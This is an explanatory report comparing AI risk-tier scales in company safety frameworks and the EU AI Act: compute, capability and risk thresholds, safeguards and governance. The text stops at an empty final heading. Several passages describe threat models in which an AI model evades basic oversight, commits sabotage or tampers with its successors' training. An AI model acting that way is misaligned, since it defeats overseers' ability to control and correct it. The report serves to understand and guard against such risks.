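# Aligning AI Risk Tiers Across Company Frameworks and Regulations

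## What is an AI risk tier?

An AI risk tier is a level on a scale of danger that carries stated duties or safeguards. Companies that build the most capable AI models publish such scales, and some governments have written their own into law. Someone reviews the evidence about a model or a particular use of AI and assigns it a level. That level determines what must happen next, such as tighter security around the model's files or a delay before release. More than a dozen of these scales now exist, and they differ in what they measure, where they draw the lines, and what follows when a model crosses one. Chemical regulators once had a similar problem with hazard labels and addressed it with a voluntary United Nations system, the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), so chemicals are an obvious place to look for evidence on the benefits and drawbacks of aligning tiers.

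*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, describes tiers as categories that specify in advance which precautions will apply to systems at each level of risk. Tiers add this advance commitment to an ordinary risk assessment. A scale without it may still be informative, but it only describes risk. Thresholds mark the boundaries between tiers, and the memo sketches a scale that runs from "acceptable" through "risky" and "dangerous" to "unacceptable". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "if-then commitment" for the same link between risk and precautions. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then its developer will add security measures, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring.

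### Hazard, risk and three kinds of threshold

A hazard, as chemical regulators use the word, is the built-in capacity of a thing to cause harm, whatever the exposure to it. Chlorine is just as poisonous in a guarded tank as in a leaking one. A model that can explain how to make a lethal pathogen has that capacity whether a million people can reach it or nobody can. (AI writers are often looser. Bengio and colleagues apply "hazard" to any event or activity with the potential to cause harm.)

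Risk is the probability and severity of harm after accounting for exposure and safeguards. In a hypothetical example, criminals attempt 1,000 cyberattacks of some type each year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If a new model raises the success rate to 3%, it adds $5 million. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses this multiplication (attempts, times chance of success, times harm per success) for AI misuse in general, then scales the result up or down according to how the developer releases the model. If the developer restricts the model to vetted users, the extra $5 million shrinks, although the model and its hazard are unchanged.

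A threshold can sit at several points along the road from computer time to human harm.

A compute threshold is a cutoff based on the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. European Union law, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Anyone with the training records can calculate this number. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the leading developers' industry body, acknowledges this advantage but recommends compute only as a first filter, because a small model may be dangerous and a large one harmless. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), experts disagreed about how useful compute thresholds are, and some objected that developers can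 game them and that they go out of date quickly. The experts widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk.

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, or help someone do. The Forum's example is a system able to give clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published company policies. These thresholds are more directly related to harm than compute is, and testers can check them more easily than they can estimate a risk. But a capability test doesn't show who will use the model or what defences they will meet.

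A risk threshold is a line defined by the probability and severity of harm. Caputo and colleagues give the example of a society that accepts a 1% chance of some serious harm but refuses a 5% chance. Aviation regulators set such thresholds by limiting the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have long accident records and a good understanding of how aircraft fail, both of which are largely missing for AI. Risk thresholds are the type closest to what people care about but also the hardest to apply, and much of the disagreement about AI scales comes from this tradeoff.

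### Why there are so many scales

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first company scale in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) introduced "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs, "modeled loosely" on the four biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Lab Manager's *Biological Safety Levels 1, 2, 3, & 4* (2010) explains that a laboratory picks its level according to the organism it works with, and that each level adds protections to those of the level below. Anthropic copied this structure. ASL-1 covered systems with no catastrophic potential, such as a program that only plays chess; ASL-2 covered the models of the time; ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of acting autonomously.

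Anthropic borrowed the biosafety scale loosely, in ways that still matter. Biosafety's top level is for pathogens that scientists already know, whereas Anthropic's upper levels were for systems that nobody had built. The company therefore promised to define each level before it trained models of the level below, and left ASL-4 undefined for the time being. The label "ASL-3" was also ambiguous. Anthropic explained in a footnote that it primarily meant a set of safety measures, as a biosafety level does, and only colloquially a model that required them. Under another footnote, a model could drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if society's defences against biological or cyber attack improved, so the scale had begun to grade what chemists call risk as well as hazard.

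The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The commitments asked each company to set its own risk thresholds and did not make Anthropic's levels a shared standard. Sixteen companies signed, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, and four more joined later. According to AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company undertook to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The companies were to take input from trusted actors, including their home governments, and to explain how they had chosen their thresholds. They could base the thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the deployment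 setting or any other relevant factor, and they did not commit to a common unit.

"Frontier safety framework" is now the usual name for a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Twelve companies had one by December 2025. Their risk scales vary, roughly as the Seoul text would lead one to expect. Bengio and colleagues list scales with two levels (OpenAI) and five levels (Nvidia), and others based on benchmark scores.

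Legislators, meanwhile, were working to their own schedules. The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024, and South Korea and California passed laws with different scopes and definitions. Some of this legislation leaves companies to define the tiers themselves. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, must define measurable risk tiers for their models, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, the thresholds they use.

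Caputo and colleagues credit the diversity of scales with letting developers experiment in a field where nobody yet knows the best method. But they object that it obscures the total, because the public is exposed to the risk from all developers at once, and risks measured on separate scales cannot be added together.

### Six questions that describe any scale

Two scales can look alike but work quite differently. Six questions reveal most of the differences. The last column gives the answers for ASL-3 as Anthropic first defined it.

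| Question | Answers that occur | ASL-3 in Anthropic's 2023 policy |
|---|---|---|
| What does the scale grade? | A model, a use of AI, or a developer | A model |
| In what unit? | FLOP, test scores, help to an attacker, deaths or dollars | Misuse risk added over search engines and textbooks; success on autonomy tasks |
| At what trigger? | A number or a form of words | A "substantial" increase in misuse risk, or 50% success on the tasks |
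| On what evidence? | Training records, benchmarks, attack by testers, expert judgement | Anthropic's evaluations, developed with outside experts |
| By whose decision? | The company, an auditor or a regulator | Anthropic |
| With what consequence? | Anything from paperwork to a halt in development | Stronger protection against theft, expert testing before deployment, and a pause if the company cannot comply |

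AI risk rules differ in what they apply to. A rule for "high-impact" AI in critical sectors, such as South Korea's, applies to a use, so it can cover a model in a hospital but not the same model in a video game. Duties may also depend on the developer's size, so two firms with equally capable models can have different duties. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that both company frameworks and compute rules set duties for developers but leave largely open who downstream may obtain a capability.

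The units of a risk tier can be hard to find. In an *International AI Safety Report* update on risk management, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) observed that many company frameworks do not explicitly link capabilities to real-world impact. The reader has to look at how the company responds to those capabilities, such as by restricting access or delaying a release, and infer how much risk it will accept.

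A model may be placed in a tier because testers have shown that it has the relevant capability, or because they could not rule that out. The tier's name does not distinguish between the two. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with heightened safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Caputo and colleagues want tiers to account for this uncertainty through safety buffers that grow with measurement error and with the severity of the tier.

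Risk tiers require two kinds of decision, where to draw the line and whether a given model has crossed it. Companies currently make most decisions of both kinds. Caputo and colleagues regard the first as a political question about how much danger a society will accept, and think governments and the public should answer it. On the second, Bengio and colleagues noted in 2026 that there was no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

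### Names, cut-off points and the thing measured

Two risk scales may disagree because they name their levels differently, use different cut-off points or measure different things, and the way to reconcile them depends on which of these is the cause.

If two companies run the same test with the same pass mark, but one calls the result "Level 2" and the other calls it "High", only the names differ. A crosswalk, a table that matches the levels of one scale to those of another without changing either, solves this problem completely. However, tiers with the same name are not necessarily equivalent. Meta's framework rules out releasing a model graded "High", whereas OpenAI may release a "High" model once it has adequate safeguards.

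Cut-off points differ even when they measure the same thing. The EU's presumption starts at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training compute, while the United States' Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required reporting from 10<sup>26</sup>. A model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is above the first threshold and below the second. A crosswalk can record this mismatch but can't remove it. Definitions of catastrophe differ even more. Anthropic's 2023 policy described thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In California's law and New York's similar RAISE Act, as Anterola and colleagues summarise them, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The dollar figures differ by more than a hundredfold, while the casualty figures are harder to compare because the state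 laws also count injuries.

To close a gap like this, someone has to change a cut-off point. Harmonization means making separate scales share definitions, measurements or cut-off points, wholly or in part. Anterola and colleagues propose a limited version, a common floor with a shared way of measuring it. The floor is a minimum trigger that everyone adopts and anyone may make stricter.

Differences in what the tiers measure are the hardest to reconcile. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model's help leads to additional expected harm at severe scale. A model can meet OpenAI's "High" definition without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, even if both companies have assessed it correctly. To translate between the two, an analyst must estimate how many attackers would use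 the model, how much more often they would succeed, and how much harm each success would cause. Neither threshold includes these numbers, so analysts who chose different ones would map the same two scales to each other differently.

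## How do the AI companies grade their own models?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all grade a model mainly by what it can do without safeguards. They disagree about which capabilities to watch and what a company must do once a model has one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is in version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind's framework is in version 3.1, from 17 April 2026. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, but the company still used its categories and levels to assess new models in November 2026, according to the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

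### Anthropic's move from levels to arguments

Anthropic ended the double meaning of its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in October 2024, in version 2.0 of its policy. Since then an ASL has been a group of safeguards, and a separate list of capability thresholds determines which models need them. This let the company match safeguards to specific abilities and correct a mistake. The first policy would have required ASL-3 protection for a model that could replicate and keep itself running without human help. A year later Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first set, didn't call for such protection, and turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing.

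Anthropic then abandoned its sequence of predefined levels. In March 2025 it withdrew its promise to define each level before building models of the level below, arguing that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". For example, a model might be close to automating AI research but still be of little use to someone planning a poisoning. With version 3.0, in February 2026, the company also stopped listing the controls that future models would need. It still uses the name ASL-3 for the protections on its existing models. For more capable models, Anthropic considers a specific list "overly rigid" and instead wants the developer to make a strong case that certain people will not become significantly more likely to cause a certain kind of catastrophe.

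Experience partly supports this. Anthropic had already dropped several details of its 2023 testing rules, such as spending 1% of compute on drawing out a model's abilities, because new research can quickly make a fixed method obsolete. But outsiders can't check an argument item by item, as they can a list of controls. Anthropic admits the difficulty, writing that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

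Version 3.4 has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons of a known kind. It crosses the second if it can replace the rare specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The third, for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", covers a system that has extensive access to sensitive assets, that people rely on heavily, and that is capable enough of independent action and subterfuge that it could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. Because this threshold depends on how a system is used as well as what it can do, a system might cross it inside an AI company, where it could tamper with the training of its successors, but not in an ordinary office. The fourth is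 for automated research. There is no threshold for cyberattacks, though both of the other companies have one.

The research threshold is the most quantitative of the four, and Anthropic has revised it twice since February 2026. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. A model also crosses it if AI progress accelerates dramatically, meaning that its pace doubles, for reasons that probably relate to automation. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, so the effective scale of training grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the pace, they would make two years of progress in one, and the scale would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times. The new pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the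 fastest pace it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second test is not met if progress is steady or slowing, even if AI is the only thing preventing a much sharper slowdown. A model could therefore do most of the research in a year when money and chips run short, and the test would still not be met. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend gives little reason to expect this. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

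Anthropic describes both what it plans to do when a model crosses a threshold and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For known weapons, the two are nearly the same. Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which include automatic classifiers that screen for dangerous content, access controls for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and security for the model's files. For novel weapons, the two differ. Anthropic recommends that the industry withstand even well-resourced attackers, probably with security at about level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. The scale grades the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by the attackers it should stop. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on the most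 worrying threats.

The company separated the two because it believes a developer who pauses alone may let others with weaker protections set the pace. This is a large retreat from the earlier policy, under which Anthropic could not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. It now commits to delay in two situations, both involving a model past the research threshold. In the first, Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained the risk, and its own protections are weaker than theirs. It may pause in other circumstances but has not promised to.

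### OpenAI's two levels and its second scale

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability closely if there is a plausible route from it to harm on that scale, if testers can measure it, if nobody could do the same damage with the tools of about 2021, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The three areas that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in 2025, after deciding that it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and moved it to the company's rules on acceptable use. OpenAI also studies nuclear weapons and long-range autonomy, among other "Research Categories", but does not grade them.

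Each category OpenAI tracks has two thresholds. "High" capabilities significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while "Critical" ones open a new route with no ready precedent. The framework once had "low" and "medium" levels, but OpenAI removed them because they had played no part in its decisions, which also means they were never really risk tiers as defined here.

The duties for "High" and "Critical" models differ mainly in timing. A "High" model needs adequate safeguards before release and suitable security while OpenAI develops it. A "Critical" model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The "High" duties vary by category. For biology, OpenAI requires security controls and protection against misuse. For cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not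 intend) before large-scale use inside the company. For self-improvement, the only specific requirement is security controls.

In 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified its "Critical" safeguards. For all three categories, its framework required it to halt further development until it had done so, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. One commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity "extremely high" and the "High" one vague, since AI might greatly strengthen human attackers well before it automated their work.

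On 18 August 2026, less than a year and a half after publishing its 2025 framework, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" threshold. The company had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. It promised to "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI graded the model "Critical" under the 2025 wording and judged the new safeguards sufficient for release. The safeguards had to cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. On 28 September, when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its safety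 practices for training.

When OpenAI applied its top tier for the first time, it spread the duties across a series of announcements. Whether the partial pause satisfied the instruction to halt depends on when the "Critical" standard counts as specified, and OpenAI specifies that standard itself.

OpenAI has a second scale in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it introduced on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal obligations in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's own approach. The newer framework has three numbered tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. It also covers harmful manipulation, but without numbered tiers. Its harm threshold is far lower than the Preparedness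 Framework's and close to California's 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

In biology and cybersecurity, Tier 2 has almost the same wording as "High", and Tier 3 almost the same as "Critical", even though the legal scale sets a much lower line for harm. OpenAI evidently did not derive either set of capability thresholds from the harm definition that accompanies it. Comparing only the definitions would therefore make the legal scale seem much stricter than its upper tiers are.

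### Google DeepMind's levels and the security attached to them

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) links capability most directly to a stated level of security. Its main thresholds are called "Critical Capability Levels". To set one, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. It has done this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and machine-learning research.

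Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework introduced a lower kind of threshold, the "Tracked Capability Level", for harm that is significant but not severe. There are two so far, one for CBRN weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the second when it understands its own deployment and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The framework gives no figure for "significant" or "severe" harm, while OpenAI's definition gives an order of magnitude.

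The company uses the RAND scale to recommend security for each critical level. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, it recommends "2+", which is RAND's level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress and level 4 for one that can fully automate the work of Google's AI research teams.

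These recommendations reflect how much security measures would slow innovation, as well as how dangerous a capability is. Google DeepMind accepts that state attackers might want a model with strong cyber abilities, but it recommends only 2+. It reasons that defenders could use automation too and society could adapt, so stricter security would probably not be worth the lost innovation. The number is a poor guide to how dangerous the company thinks the capability is.

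Google DeepMind considers a model below every threshold acceptable for further development and release. Before externally releasing a model above a misuse threshold, the company must judge that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. For a critical level, it also prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have done this. Further development and ordinary internal use do not require this judgement, because the company considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by staff. For the research and stealth thresholds, the same review covers high-risk internal uses, such as automating research, as well as external release.

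Google DeepMind may accept less security than it recommends if its protection matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. It states that the whole field would have to adopt the standard for security level 4.

### The wording side by side

The table paraphrases the thresholds in the three areas the companies most often share. Its rows follow the order of each company's scale, so two cells in the same row may not describe equally dangerous models.

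| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons, first threshold | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | High: gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, to create known threats | Tracked: helps actors with low to medium resources, with a material risk of significant but not severe harm (includes nuclear and radiological) |
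| Biological and chemical weapons, second threshold | Replaces the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop and use a novel weapon | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or carries out the full production cycle of a biological threat without people | Critical: helps the same actors enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Cyberattack | None | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably hardened targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and executes novel attacks from a general goal | Critical: helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
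| AI research | Could replace the whole research staff at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly through automation | High: equivalent to a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | Acceleration: has helped to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. Automation: can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost |

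Even the closest pair of cells, Anthropic's and OpenAI's first thresholds for weapons, differs in scope. Both thresholds concern people with basic training. Anthropic's requires weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", while OpenAI's covers known biological or chemical threats in general and relies on the company's definition of severe harm to set the scale.

The companies also use different baselines to measure how much help a model gives. OpenAI compares a novice using the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's example for novel weapons is a world with only the best models of 2023. A baseline fixed in the past keeps the threshold constant, but as search engines and existing models improve, the comparison becomes less informative about how much danger a new release adds today.

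The research thresholds use both predictions and past events. Anthropic's replacement test is based on what a model could do. Google DeepMind's acceleration level applies to a model that "has been used" to speed up development, so the company can recognise it only after the speed-up has happened. OpenAI has one test of each kind for its "Critical" level and calls them a leading and a lagging indicator. A company that relies on a lagging indicator will be late with any safeguard that was needed before the acceleration began.

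### Evidence, decisions and rivals

Anthropic has largely stopped naming in advance the tests that a model must pass. Its 2023 policy relied on specified evaluations. In 2024 it replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, because fixed tests might miss new risks or trigger too early. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has presented its evidence in Risk Reports, published every three to six months, on how capabilities, threats and safeguards combine. In February 2026 it acknowledged that confidently ruling out that a model had reached its research threshold, as the threshold stood before the rewrite, was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

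OpenAI tests its models in two stages. It first runs automated tests, with scores chosen in advance to indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. It may then run slower investigations, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out. The final grade is a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so reaching the indicative score does not settle it.

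Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels to warn that a model may reach them before the next full assessment. When assessing whether a model can automate AI research, the company can also look at its own progress, reasoning that no outsider is likely to put much more effort into this than it does. This is sensible, but it makes the most important evidence the hardest for outsiders to examine.

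Each company decides in its own way whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards suffice. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision and report it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind refers only to "the appropriate governance function".

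Anthropic has gone furthest towards outside review. It must obtain an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The trust can also request a review at any time. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, which asks them to publish their disagreements but gives them no veto. In a separate check, roughly once a year, a third party assesses whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

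All three companies also let their rivals' conduct affect their own decisions. OpenAI may relax its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a "High" or "Critical" system without comparable safeguards. It must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully increase, and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind considers other public models' capabilities and safeguards when it assesses how much risk its own release would add. Anthropic may make a similar argument, but if that argument plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and the trust must approve the report, and Anthropic must publish an analysis of its competitors.

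The reasoning behind these clauses is plausible, since withholding help that anyone can get elsewhere prevents little harm. But the clauses make a tier's duties depend on what competitors release. If a careless competitor released a similar model in May, a developer's model could need less protection in June than in March while staying at the same level. The clauses also give each developer a reason to portray its rivals as careless, which is presumably why OpenAI and Anthropic attached conditions.

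### The wider spread

The February 2025 version of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* started from catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, then identified scenarios that could produce them. A model was "Critical" if it would uniquely enable such a scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk, and Meta would stop developing it. A model was "High" if it gave significant help without enabling the whole scenario, and Meta would not release it. Meta could release "Moderate" models with suitable safeguards. Because mitigation could lower a model's level, Meta's levels came closer than OpenAI's do to measuring the risk that remains after mitigation.

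Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025, which has the same name as OpenAI's legal document, graded models on four levels, from low to critical, for weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. Models that did well enough on general benchmarks went on to a deeper assessment. Models graded high or critical needed further review and safeguards before deployment.

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, from the same month, had a single critical threshold, with no intermediate grade, in each of three areas: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. The company committed not to deploy a model past a threshold without appropriate safeguards.

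xAI took a different approach in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, and set numerical limits on behaviour. A deployed system should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries about dangerous subjects, and should give dishonest answers less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. Anyone with the questions can check such figures, which is more than one can say for "meaningful" or "significant" help. But the first figure measures how well a safeguard works. A model with no dangerous knowledge and a dangerous model that reliably refuses would both pass.

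Two studies have compared the whole group. METR's survey found capability thresholds in most of the policies. It also looked for common elements such as protection of model weights, safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting, and rules on when to test. Most companies therefore work from a similar outline, but their commitments under the same heading can be very different, as Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's treatment of level 4 security shows.

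In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the quality of twelve frameworks by scoring them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to set quantitative limits on acceptable risk or to specify capability thresholds at which they would pause development.

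These scores rate published commitments, so a company's practice could be better or worse than its framework suggests. They also depend on how far one thinks AI developers should imitate industries with long accident records. The 52% ceiling still means that nearly half of what the scores measure was missing even from the best parts of all twelve frameworks combined, so companies could not have filled those gaps by copying one another.

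## How does the European Union grade AI risk?

The European Union's AI Act contains two risk scales. One covers AI systems, which are products built with AI models, and grades their uses from banned practices down to uses with almost no duties. The other grades general-purpose models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and has a single raised level, "systemic risk". Both scales are law, although companies fill in most of the detail of the model scale.

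According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European Commission's 2021 proposal distinguished "unacceptable", "high" and "limited" risks. The Council and the Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models. As of December 2026, regulators can enforce that chapter's duties on new models, but not yet the duties on high-risk uses.

### Four levels for uses

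Article 5 of the Act bans the practices in the top tier. One is social scoring, where an organisation rates people on their social behaviour and then treats them badly in an unrelated setting. Each ban has its own test. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider (the company that supplies the system) breaks the new rules if it intends the system to produce such material, or if the output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The same image generator may therefore be legal with good filters and illegal without them, so even the banned tier depends partly on safeguards.

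A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is to be a product covered by EU safety law, or a safety component of one, if that law requires an independent body to check the product before sale. Software that controls the dose in a hospital infusion pump would probably qualify. The Omnibus excluded components that serve only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

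The other way a system can be high-risk is by having a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) names employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the areas covered. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk for this reason. A provider can avoid the label by showing that a listed system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this assessment before sale and register the system. A tool that converts CVs into a common format might be exempt, but one that scores the applicants would not be, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people.

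Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout each system's life, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight. They must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Many providers of Annex III systems may carry out this assessment themselves.

Transparency duties depend on what people see or hear. Chatbots, such as those used in customer service, must tell users that they are dealing with an AI, deepfakes need a label, and AI-generated content must carry machine-readable marks (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). These duties can apply on top of others, which the pyramid usually used to illustrate the Act does not show. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and must also identify itself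 as an AI.

No duties specific to this risk level apply to all other AI systems, such as spam filters. Their providers and professional users must still help their staff understand AI. Before the Omnibus softened this general duty, they had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently.

### One line for models

The Act's scale for models starts from capability. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the Act's rules for the most advanced models, includes the legal definition of systemic risk. Such a risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities" and able to spread at scale through products built on a model. It must also significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society.

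The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51* classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if technical evaluation shows high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

High-impact capabilities are defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the field advances, while the numerical threshold stays the same until someone changes it. A model that was exceptional when its developer trained it can therefore be ordinary three years later and still be above the threshold.

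The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter raised this problem in July 2025. In a statement published with *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, they wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and suggested raising it, adding capability-based thresholds or giving companies a quick way to contest the presumption. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still set the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup>.

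The European Commission's text of *Article 52* sets out the procedure. A company that plans to train a model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, for example, must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, which may be before training begins. With the notification, it may argue that, "exceptionally", the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. A general-purpose model that used its compute inefficiently and performs far below its rivals might be such an exception. The burden of proof is on the company. If it does not substantiate its arguments well enough, the Commission must reject them, and the model keeps its systemic-risk status.

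The Commission can also designate a model trained with, say, 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. Under one criterion, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it. Reach can therefore count towards designation, whereas the main company thresholds have no equivalent criterion. The provider of a designated model may ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons. The Commission must publish and update a list of systemic-risk models.

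All providers of general-purpose models must document them and have a policy on copyright, with some exceptions for open-source models. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires providers to evaluate the model (including by having testers attack it), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its infrastructure against attack. The article doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk or divide systemic-risk models into further levels.

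### How the Code of Practice adds tiers

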